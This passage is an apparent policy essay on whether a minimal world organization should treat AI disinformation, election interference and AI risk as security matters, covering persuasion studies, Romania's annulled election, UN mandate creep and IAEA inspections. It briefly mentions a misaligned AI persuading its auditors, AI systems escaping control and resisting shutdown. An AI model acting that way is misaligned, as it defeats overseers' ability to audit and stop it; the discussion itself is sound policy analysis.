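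Somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable. American officials called existential risk a distraction in 2025, and it is unclear whether they were being unreasonable or just read weak evidence differently. If the world organization could dismiss such objections, it would be deciding the limits of its own powers, which a minimal organization may not do. If each government judged its own objections, every government would have a veto. Governments may also object for selfish reasons that their citizens don't share, and future generations can't object at all.

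The approach also gives no clear answer at a risk of one in 1,000. Marland could reasonably reject a rule that forbids the release, and Tessia could reasonably reject one that allows it. Without a rule, the company could go ahead, so having no rule would not be neutral. Scanlon would compare the strength of the two objections, but that means weighing present patients against future generations, and the two peoples already disagree about how to do that.

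## Are AI disinformation and election interference security matters?

Disinformation is false information that people spread to mislead others. AI makes it cheaper to produce and lets a campaign argue with each voter individually. António Guterres named disinformation as one of three risks that unregulated AI poses to peace when he addressed the Security Council in November 2026. According to Xinhua, he argued that parties cannot agree on peace if they cannot agree on what is real.

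This argument applies well to wars that are already under way. A ceasefire lasts only if both sides accept roughly the same account of who broke it. If a forged video shows one army shelling a village during a truce, the other army may retaliate before anyone has checked the video. But people in peaceful countries also disagree bitterly about facts, so the argument doesn't show that every widespread falsehood threatens international peace. Guterres proposed two modest remedies, neither of which requires an order from the Council. He wanted people to meet in person to rebuild trust, and technology companies to detect campaigns that spread falsehoods and incite violence.

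### When speech breaks international law

The strongest precedent for treating speech as a security matter comes from Rwanda. During the 1994 genocide, announcers on a private radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines, urged Hutu listeners to kill Tutsi and sometimes read out victims' names and hiding places. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with good and poor reception and attributed about a tenth of participation in the killing to the station. Other researchers think it had less influence.

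In November 1994 the Council used its Chapter VII powers to create a tribunal for Rwanda. In 2003, in what lawyers call the media case, the tribunal convicted two of the station's founders and a newspaper editor of genocide and of direct and public incitement to commit it. Four years later, the appeals judges overturned some of the convictions and defined incitement more narrowly. A speaker had to call directly for genocide, although coded words could count if the audience understood them. They found that the station's broadcasts before the killing began had stirred up ethnic hatred but had not directly incited genocide.

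A true statement can be incitement. Someone who broadcasts a family's real address so a mob can find them is inciting murder just as much as someone who invents a Tutsi plot. A court can therefore punish incitement without deciding which political claims are true.

Election interference may break a different rule, which forbids states to intervene in each other's internal affairs. In its 1986 ruling on American support for armed rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when a state uses coercion over matters that another state may decide freely, such as its political system. An election is plainly one of those matters, but what counts as coercion is less clear. A government that hacks into election computers and changes the count takes the decision away from the voters, and Britain and the United States have said that this would break the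 rule. Spreading false stories leaves people free to vote as they like, and lawyers disagree about whether deception on a large enough scale can amount to coercion.

### The dispute over "information security"

A body that decides which claims are false ends up ruling on political speech. Politicians exaggerate, make predictions and accuse each other of things nobody can yet prove, and governments often dismiss reports of their own crimes as lies. In 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces. A court then sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for talking about the killing of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha.

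Governments have argued about this at the UN since 1998, when Russia introduced the first General Assembly resolution on information security. Security Council Report explains that "information security" covers the content people see as well as the computers that carry it, and that supporters of the term often link it to a state's right to regulate information on its territory. Western governments prefer the term "cybersecurity", which means protecting computers, networks and data. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct under which countries would cooperate against information that undermined other countries' political and social stability. Western critics saw this as permission to censor, since almost any successful opposition movement undermines stability in some sense.

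The United States raised the same worry at the Council's first AI meeting in 2023. Its deputy ambassador, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, said no country should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", ThePrint reported. AI makes the worry more serious because a government can now use software to read every post and remove the ones it dislikes.

Neither side has been consistent. The European Union banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in 2022, partly because of what they broadcast, and Russia runs covert influence campaigns abroad while demanding protection from foreign ones. Even democracies disagree about which falsehoods the law should punish. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, while the American Constitution generally protects it. A world organization that set one rule on falsehood would have to overrule one of these countries, though each has historical reasons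 for its position.

### How persuasive is AI?

Talking about politics with a chatbot can change people's political views. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment before the 2024 American presidential election, in which 2,306 US citizens talked with a model that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The model slightly strengthened support among people who already favored its candidate and had a larger effect on people who opposed that candidate. The researchers found similar effects in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them.

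*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Models told only to be persuasive shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.6 points for models told to use facts and evidence. In one experiment, more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

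The researchers also trained a small open-weight model to choose its most persuasive replies, and it then persuaded people at least as well as a much larger commercial model. Limits on frontier AI would therefore do little to prevent mass persuasion, because people can run small models on a laptop.

AI can also out-persuade skilled humans. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters they had coached. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. The researchers also warn that an AI system with the wrong goals could persuade the people auditing it, which would make persuasion part of the loss-of-control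 problem.

AI can influence people's political actions as well as their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that a conversation with AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathized with the cause.

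Few people have such a conversation outside an experiment, though. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used in everyday life. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A single open argument moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret arguments had an effect of about 1 percentage point and the open argument about 21.

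Although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40 percent of the group never encountered the secret argument. The group was also somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased. This is the best evidence so far against the fear that an AI company could secretly shift a country's public opinion. It is less informative about foreign governments, which usually work through fake accounts and news sites, and the topic, basic income, was not on the ballot.

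### What has AI done in real elections?

AI was widely used in the elections of 2024, but researchers have not shown that it decided any of them. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (International Panel on the Information Environment, 2025) collected 215 incidents from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year. This count indicates how widely AI was used, but not how many votes it changed. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people had overestimated AI's influence and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that researchers found no conclusive evidence that AI content had directly altered a major result, although they feared that it was eroding trust.

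Much of the political material people make with AI isn't meant to fool anyone. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives the example of obviously artificial images, and finds that deceptive deepfakes (realistic fakes of people or events) were rarer in 2024 than researchers had expected.

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) examined 187,778 posts on three social media platforms. The study's software flagged 5.9 percent of the images as AI-generated, including artwork and jokes. Harmful political deepfakes drew only 0.1 percent of views on X. The true numbers were probably higher, because the software had missed about a fifth of the fakes in an earlier test. Realistic fabricated scenes were rare but got more attention than most other political fakes.

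American campaigns then began using AI on a much larger scale. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts their spending on promoting these ads at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The ads didn't sway voters, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas. His victory by itself is weak evidence that the fakes had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. In a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), only 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election.

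Nobody can rerun an election without AI to see what would have changed, and a shift of one percentage point could decide a close race. But even if AI caused such a shift, the harm would be far less severe than an AI catastrophe.

### Romania's annulled election

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist friendly towards Russia, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23 percent of the vote. He had done much of his campaigning on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. On December 6, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, citing undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI.

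They relied heavily on intelligence documents that the president had just declassified. According to the documents, about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active shortly before the vote, and one supporter had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The documents also described more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems and suggested that a foreign state was involved.

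The public evidence clearly showed that somebody had paid for promotion that the candidate had not declared. The documents did not prove that Russia had organized the promotion, and Russia denied interfering. Romanian journalists later reported that the tax authority had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which was in the government and had its own candidate. AI's role was even less clear, since most published details concerned paid influencers and coordinated accounts. Nobody showed that the cyberattacks had changed the count, or established how many voters the videos had persuaded.

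The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election solely on the basis of classified intelligence, because the public cannot check it. That seems right, even if the Romanian judges had good reason to be alarmed. They were at least ruling on their own country's election, whereas Russia would have helped decide the case if it had gone to the Security Council.

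### A faked order to launch missiles

Suppose someone releases a video in which a president appears to order a nuclear attack. The president's own missile crews would probably ignore it, because they need authenticated codes to launch. A country that believed it was the target would be more likely to react.

Something similar has happened without AI. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. A cloned voice would make such a hoax much easier.

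Stopping a faked presidential order fits a minimal mandate well, because the feared harm is a war between states. Whether the president gave the order is also a question of fact, and the Council could stop the fake without silencing anyone's political opinion. It could require governments to maintain secure lines for checking such messages. Nuclear-armed states have good reasons to set up these lines themselves, so the Council would mostly be useful where two rivals had failed to do so.

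### Calls for mass killing

AI could help someone incite a massacre by translating calls for violence into every local language or imitating a trusted priest's voice. Preventing this also fits the mandate, because incitement to genocide is part of a wrong that Habermas's negative duties forbid.

In 2004, during the conflict in Côte d'Ivoire, the Council demanded that the authorities stop radio and television programmes that incited hatred and violence. It also provided for travel bans and asset freezes against people who publicly incited hatred and violence. The Council could respond in much the same way if the message came from a chatbot or a cloned voice.

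Timing is a problem, though. The Rwandan appeals judges found that the radio station directly incited genocide only in broadcasts made after the killing had started, which was too late for prevention. They did uphold the newspaper editor's conviction for inciting genocide in articles published before it began, but a trial held years later could not prevent it either. The Council can act on a threat without waiting for a crime. But the earlier it acts, the more it has to judge speech that is hateful but doesn't call for murder, and the closer it comes to censorship. A reasonable compromise would be to act before a massacre only when there are other signs of preparation, such as militias collecting weapons or lists of names.

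### Covert foreign campaigns

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to plant false news. The operatives had invented seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Some legitimate outlets published the stories.

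There is a serious argument for including these campaigns in the mandate, because a minimal world organization leaves contested values to each people, and a foreign government that secretly poses as local citizens interferes with that choice. The organization could forbid the hidden sponsorship and ignore the content, so it would not have to decide what was true. This rule would also cover cases that a ban on falsehood would miss, as when Russian military intelligence stole and leaked real Democratic Party emails in 2016.

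Proving who is behind a campaign is much harder, as Romania found. The rule would also need careful limits, or governments would use it against foreign-funded newspapers and human rights groups. The major powers probably do not accept a duty to stay out of other countries' elections, either. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in foreign elections between 1946 and 2000. The United States made 81 of them, and many were secret.

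The measured effects of AI persuasion don't justify sanctions or force either. National courts should handle most covert campaigning, with governments exchanging evidence and eventually agreeing on a treaty on hidden state sponsorship. The Council would have a stronger case for acting if a foreign government falsified the vote count or used fakes to start fighting, because it could point to coercion or violence.

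### Deepfakes at home

When a politician uses a deepfake against a rival in the same country, there is usually no foreign wrongdoer and no threat of war. Voters, journalists and courts can respond, and they can also decide how much satire or exaggeration to tolerate.

Governments may not respond well to AI disinformation in elections. About half of American states have laws on deceptive AI content in elections. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined material from 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025 and found that campaigns used more AI over time and often did not disclose it. Candidates in states with these laws did not use measurably less AI overall, although federal candidates in those states used modestly less. The laws mostly cover deceptive material, so this doesn't show that candidates were breaking them.

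Weak national laws are a poor reason to give the Security Council authority over AI disinformation and election interference. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the AI ads that Deck describes, so even a neutral rule would have affected Republicans far more than Democrats. American legislators who write such a rule have to answer to American voters, unlike the ambassadors on the Council.

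## Do limited security mandates stay limited?

Governments that agree to a narrow mandate for AI also have to consider mandate creep, the gradual growth of an institution's tasks beyond the original ones. In a history of the International Labour Organization, the UN and the World Bank, the legal scholar Guy Fiti Sinclair describes how such bodies have expanded their powers without formally amending their founding treaties. A minimal world organization might expand in the same way, even though states would formally have to grant any new power by treaty.

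### How mandates grow

The simplest cause is vague wording. If a resolution allows "all necessary measures", the people who want to act usually decide what is necessary.

Officials' interests and habits also affect whether a mandate stays limited. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore's *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* argues that international officials have their own power, which comes from their expertise and from rules that people accept as impersonal. They use it to define problems, and one task tends to lead to the next. Once the UN trains a country's police, the country seems to need judges to try suspects, then lawyers, then a legal code. When officials widened the meaning of "security" after the Cold War, they also created reasons to intervene more, mostly in poorer countries.

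A limited mandate can expand even if officials are not greedy for power, because a conscientious inspector who wants to prevent a disaster can always find something else worth inspecting. Ege (2020), in *What international bureaucrats really want*, reviewed 39 journal articles and found that most describe international officials as responsible and less self-centred than economic theories predict.

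The Council also delegates details to committees, which work mostly in private and attract less attention than the Council. A lack of expertise may not stop such bodies from taking on new subjects. *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource* describes how officials at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, took the lead on bioethics by recruiting outside specialists, though they lacked relevant knowledge themselves.

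Some expansions happen suddenly, when an organization openly takes on new powers during a crisis, usually with the support of the strongest states. In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) calls these expansions "authority leaps" to distinguish them from slow creep, and finds that the new powers tend to become permanent.

Governments can also use an international body to get around opposition at home. A minister who cannot persuade parliament to pass a surveillance law can help write the same requirement into a Council resolution and then tell parliament that the country has an international duty to comply.

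In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu (2026) tested when organizations take on new subjects. The study used 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024, since advertisements show what work an organization assigns. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, organizations outside the field shifted about 24 percentage points of their recruitment focus towards AI and telecommunications, but only if their leading member state had made AI a priority. The others showed no significant change. Organizations can also narrow their scope. In the year after Donald Trump's election in 2016, development organizations led by the United States reduced their focus on climate by about 26 points.

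The AI figure should be read with some caution. Liu combined AI with telecommunications because few jobs concerned AI alone, and classed the United States as uninterested in international AI governance although its UN speeches mentioned AI. Still, the results suggest that both sides of an old argument are partly right. Interviews with staff indicated that senior officials usually took the initiative, as Barnett and Finnemore would expect, but acted on guesses about what their most powerful member wanted. A body that monitored AI would probably grow in the same way.

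### Terrorism without a definition

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 on September 28, 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington and without public debate. Colombia's deputy ambassador, Andrés Franco, later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" The resolution required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets, tighten its borders and share intelligence. Some of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that most countries had not yet ratified, so the Council imposed duties they had been free to refuse. According to Kreuder-Sonnen, the United States wrote most of the text, with some British help, and in effect exported its own counter-terrorism laws.

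The resolution had no expiry date and did not define terrorism, so each government could use its own definition. Governments had argued for decades about whether the word covers armed resistance to foreign occupation, and including a definition would probably have prevented the Council from voting unanimously. Kreuder-Sonnen reports that the consequences were worst in smaller developing countries, where governments used the new duties against their opponents. For example, an Ethiopian court sentenced the journalist Eskinder Nega to eighteen years in prison under a broad anti-terrorism law from 2009. The Council's demand for tough laws gave such governments a respectable excuse, although it had not asked for anything of the kind. In 2004 the Council described the acts it had in mind, but many countries had already written their laws.

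The duties also grew. The Council set up a committee to monitor compliance and later gave it a staff of experts. The 2001 text said only that states should control their borders and prevent the forging of travel documents. In 2017 Resolution 2396 required every state to collect airline passengers' records and biometric data, such as fingerprints or facial images. Each step had a plausible connection to terrorism, and the subject never formally changed. A quarter of a century after the attacks, the committee and its experts are turning to militants' use of AI.

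### The blacklist and Mr Kadi

In October 1999 the Council used Resolution 1267 to impose sanctions on the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden. A year later it extended the asset freeze to bin Laden and his associates for twelve months. In January 2002, after the Taliban had lost power, the Council dropped the end date and the connection to Afghanistan, which turned a measure against one regime into a worldwide blacklist of individuals.

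A committee of Council members could add a person to the list without a hearing, and the person had no court to appeal to. Banks then froze the person's accounts. At first there was no standard exception for food and rent. A Canadian judge later compared a listed man to the accused in Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, went onto the list in October 2001. He challenged the European Union law that had frozen his money. A lower court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to examine a measure that carried out a Council decision. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, holding that European laws must respect fundamental rights whatever their origin, and that Kadi had never had a chance to answer the evidence. It struck down the freeze as it applied to him, but did not claim authority over the Council.

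European governments now had to choose between disobeying their own court and disobeying the Council. In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests to be removed from the list. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect automatically unless the whole committee rejects it or a member refers it to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, after almost eleven years. The following July, the European court ruled that none of the allegations against him justified the sanctions.

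The Council retreated over the list but kept its power to legislate, which it used again in 2004 for weapons of mass destruction. In E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen points out that most permanent members wanted to keep both, so power alone cannot explain the difference. He thinks critics of the list had better arguments than critics of legislation, because the list violated the rights of identifiable people, while legislation mainly affected the sovereignty of states. The sense of crisis had also faded by 2008, whereas fear of terrorism was still strong in 2004.

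This explanation is good but understates the court's role. Lawyers and human rights groups had criticized the list for years, but the Council made its largest concessions only after judges showed that they could stop a continent from enforcing the list.

### From protecting civilians to removing a government

In early 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on Benghazi, the centre of a revolt against his rule in Libya, and he had promised to show the rebels there no mercy. On March 17 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorized states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and created a no-fly zone. Ten members voted in favour, and Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained.

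Air strikes stopped the advance within days. But in mid-April the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. France gave weapons to the rebels. NATO kept bombing Gaddafi's forces far from any threatened city until the government fell in August. Rebels killed him in October after an air strike hit his convoy.

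The intervening governments made a serious argument that Gaddafi's army would endanger civilians as long as he commanded it, so protecting them meant defeating him. But the same is true of almost any government that attacks its own people. By that reasoning, almost any mandate to protect civilians from their government is also a mandate to change that government, and the countries that abstained had not agreed to that. A committee of the British House of Commons concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention had drifted into "an opportunist policy of regime change".

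On October 4, 2011, Russia and China vetoed a draft Security Council resolution condemning the repression in Syria, although it did not authorize force or impose sanctions. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. Russia also had an ally and a naval base to protect in Syria, so it might have vetoed the draft anyway. But the stretching of the Libya mandate gave Russia an argument that other governments found persuasive, and Syrians bore some of the consequences.

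### The same paths for AI

The first risk is that monitoring computing turns into general surveillance. Suppose the Council required every large data centre to report training runs above a certain size. As methods improve, developers need less computing to train an equally capable model, so inspectors would have a sound technical reason to lower the threshold. Over time, inspections would spread from a handful of companies to universities and small firms. Many dangers also come from using a model rather than training it. To detect those, data centres would have to record what their customers ask AI systems to do. This resembles the step from guarding borders to fingerprinting every passenger, but the records would reveal much more, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics.

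Governments could also misuse a resolution against "unsafe AI", as they did the one against terrorism. They already mean different things by "safety". China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. If the Council told all states to suppress unsafe systems without defining them, an official could ban a chatbot that answered questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and report the ban to the UN as compliance. A journalist who ran an open-weight model on a laptop to keep the police from reading her notes might also be breaking the law, because nobody could monitor her model.

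An emergency limit could also outlast its emergency. After a serious incident, the Council might suspend all training above some level until experts understood what had gone wrong. If the resolution had no end date, lifting the suspension would take another resolution, which any permanent member could veto. This happened with the sanctions the Council imposed on Iraq in 1990. The United States and Britain kept them largely in place until 2003, although other members wanted to end them. The countries that were ahead in AI when a suspension began would have the most to gain from keeping it.

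Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen warn in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health* that emergency powers make it easier to treat the next problem as an emergency. A body that already inspected data centres for signs of loss of control would be a convenient place to send complaints about fraud, fake videos or copyright.

The Libyan case suggests a different danger. If the Council authorized states to disable a runaway AI system, and they used the opportunity to cripple a rival's computing industry, Russia or China would have a good reason to veto a similar authorization the next time a system escaped.

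Kreuder-Sonnen's comparison suggests that limits on AI training would be hard to reverse, at least while people were still afraid. Like the duties in Resolution 1373, they would fall mainly on states and companies, and they would produce few sympathetic victims like Kadi. Surveillance of users would affect individuals, but most would never know that anyone had read their messages.

### How the safeguards performed

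A list of powers keeps a security mandate limited if it includes clear prohibitions and leaves out open-ended phrases. Resolution 1973 on Libya clearly prohibited "a foreign occupation force of any form", and no such force arrived, although some countries sent small teams of advisers. But the intervening countries stretched the phrase "all necessary measures" to cover a seven-month air war. The same paragraph also contained an exception to the arms embargo, which France and the United States read as permission to arm the rebels. For AI, a resolution could allow inspectors to record how much computing a data centre uses and for how long, but forbid them to read customers' data.

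The case for narrow definitions rests mostly on what happened when the Security Council left terrorism undefined. Governments passed laws that could be turned against journalists, and the Council's later description of terrorism did not fix those laws, so a definition has to be there from the start. The 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction, which defined its main terms, has been harder to use against journalists.

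*Expiry dates.* The twelve-month limit on the bin Laden sanctions lasted only until their first renewal. This is fairly typical. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) found that more than 85 percent of active UN mandates contain no instructions for review or termination. Peacekeeping missions are an exception, but even where a review is due, the report describes an "inertia" that makes renewal the default. CGTN's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on mandate creation, implementation* (2026) reported that the General Assembly voted 168 to 4 on March 31, 2026, with Russia opposed, to adopt principles for creating and reviewing mandates. States that propose a new mandate will have to justify it, and the secretary-general is due to identify inactive and duplicate ones by the end of March 2027. However, the Assembly cannot impose these requirements on the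 Security Council.

An expiry date at least reverses the effect of the veto, because a single permanent member can then end a measure by blocking its renewal, instead of prolonging it by blocking its repeal. If the Libyan mandate had lasted ninety days, NATO would have needed Russia's and China's agreement to continue, and would probably not have got it. The campaign might then have stayed within its original purpose, or it might have stopped with Gaddafi's army still able to attack. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed, although the sanctions remained. Expiry dates therefore suit coercive measures, such as a ban on training, better than they suit the inspectors who check compliance.

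*Independent review* has the best record of the four safeguards, because it got people removed from the list. But it arrived late, and the ombudsperson deals only with the list for al-Qaida and the Islamic State, so people on the Council's other sanctions lists have no equivalent. Governments may also withhold the secret evidence behind a listing. An AI developer could not wait eleven years, or even one, since a model that the Council had wrongly stopped would be obsolete by then. A reviewer would need authority to see the evidence within days, and national courts would need to be willing to refuse enforcement if the Council ignored the reviewer's finding.

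### When a mandate is too small

Many people who work on the Security Council would find this worry misplaced, because too much power is hardly the Council's main problem. It failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda and the war in Syria, which killed hundreds of thousands of people after 2011. The Center on International Cooperation finds that the Council has also lagged behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as monitoring sanctions.

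However, mandate creep and inaction often have the same cause. Powerful states decide which mandates grow and which go unused, and Liu's evidence from job advertisements also suggests this. The two problems can reinforce each other, as when overreach in Libya helped to justify inaction on Syria.

The better objection is that a strict mandate may not keep up with the technology. If the Council had defined dangerous AI by the amount of computing used in training, a developer could build an equally dangerous system with less and stay within the rules. An emergency may also require a step that nobody thought to list. In 2003 the World Health Organization, without legal authority, warned travellers away from areas affected by SARS, a new and deadly form of pneumonia. A rule against every unlisted action would have forbidden this warning, which Kreuder-Sonnen thinks probably saved lives. Governments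 later made many of the organization's new powers legal.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is both strict and adaptable. It bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including chemicals unknown when it was drafted, and separately lists particular chemicals for inspectors to check. When attackers used the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, it was not listed, but using it was already illegal. The same structure could work for AI. The ban would cover a few named harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or releasing a system designed to resist shutdown, and would change only if states amended it. A separate technical list would set out which models and data centres need inspection, and experts could revise it without changing the ban. They would have to work faster than the convention's member states, which took twenty months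 after Salisbury to agree to add Novichok to their list.

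## Could a technical agency like the IAEA stay neutral?

Many proposals would have an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employ the experts who keep such a list of models and data centres. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. A similar agency for AI could suit a minimal world organization well, because inspectors would establish the facts and the Security Council would only have to decide how to respond. But this works only if governments trust the inspectors' findings, and they have often accused the IAEA of serving one side.

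### How the IAEA works

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept the IAEA's checks, called safeguards. Each government declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants. Operators keep accounts of what they received, shipped and have left. Inspectors check these accounts by weighing and sampling the material, and they leave seals and cameras to monitor the stores between visits. The figures never match exactly, because instruments have errors and some uranium sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore need a rule for when a gap is large enough to suggest that material has been diverted.

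The IAEA measures gaps in nuclear material accounts against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that the agency aims to detect the loss of one such quantity within a month.

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent in June 2025. Uranium-235 makes up at most 60 percent of that, or about 265 kilograms, which equals ten and a half significant quantities. This is why Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that the stockpile could be enough for as many as 10 bombs, as PBS reported.

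In 2024 inspectors visited more than 1,300 facilities and made over 3,000 checks, according to the IAEA. But inspectors can't find an undeclared plant just by checking declared material. An extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives them access to more places and information. By June 2026 the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in 75 countries was in peaceful use, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion". It was still evaluating another 63 countries that had accepted the protocol, the EU noted.

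Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, the director general and staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member governments promise not to influence them. The staff answer to a Board of Governors from 35 countries. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology and that the whole membership elects the other 22. Most decisions need a simple majority, and nobody has a veto.

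The IAEA's technical staff describe what happened, but governments decide whether it counts as non-compliance. Inspectors who find a violation report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board, which is made up of member governments. If the Board agrees that the country has not complied, it tells the country to correct the violation and informs the Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its own help and suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, but only the Council can impose sanctions.

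### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered and dismantled a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that ordinary safeguards had missed. They left in 1998, and the Security Council sent them back in November 2002. A separate UN commission looked for chemical and biological weapons. American officials claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger and had sought aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich it.

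On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the Niger documents were not authentic and that he had no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. After three months of inspections, his staff had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the United States and its allies invaded days later. American investigators eventually confirmed that Iraq had not revived the programme.

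ElBaradei's staff had reached a conclusion that the United States, the IAEA's largest funder, did not want, which is good evidence of independence. The conclusion was correct, but it did not prevent the war. The United States later opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but he got one because other governments supported him.

José Bustani was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. He wanted Iraq to join the convention, which would have brought in his inspectors and, he believed, made war harder to justify. The United States accused him of mismanagement and called for his removal. In April 2002 member governments dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful a year later, but he had already been replaced. The head of an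 AI agency could come under the same pressure after clearing a model that a major funder wanted to stop.

### Iran's missing uranium

An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002. The IAEA's Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran. India voted for the finding shortly after agreeing on the outline of its own nuclear deal with Washington. The inspectors' evidence mattered, but diplomacy affected when the Board acted on it and how its members voted.

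In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually reduced the inspectors' access.

On June 12, 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. It also declared that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. That is a much weaker claim than saying Iran was building a bomb, and Grossi said days later that he had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Israel attacked on June 13, the day inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of preparing the way for the attacks, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

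Israel had planned its attack long before the report, which therefore probably did not cause it. But Iran's complaint is hard to dismiss entirely, because inspectors cannot control how a country's enemies use even an accurate, careful report.

Attempts to bring the inspectors back have mostly failed. A September 2025 agreement on access lasted until November, when Iran cancelled it on the day the Board passed another critical resolution. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In June, Grossi said that an interim deal between Washington and Tehran required access for inspectors, while Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

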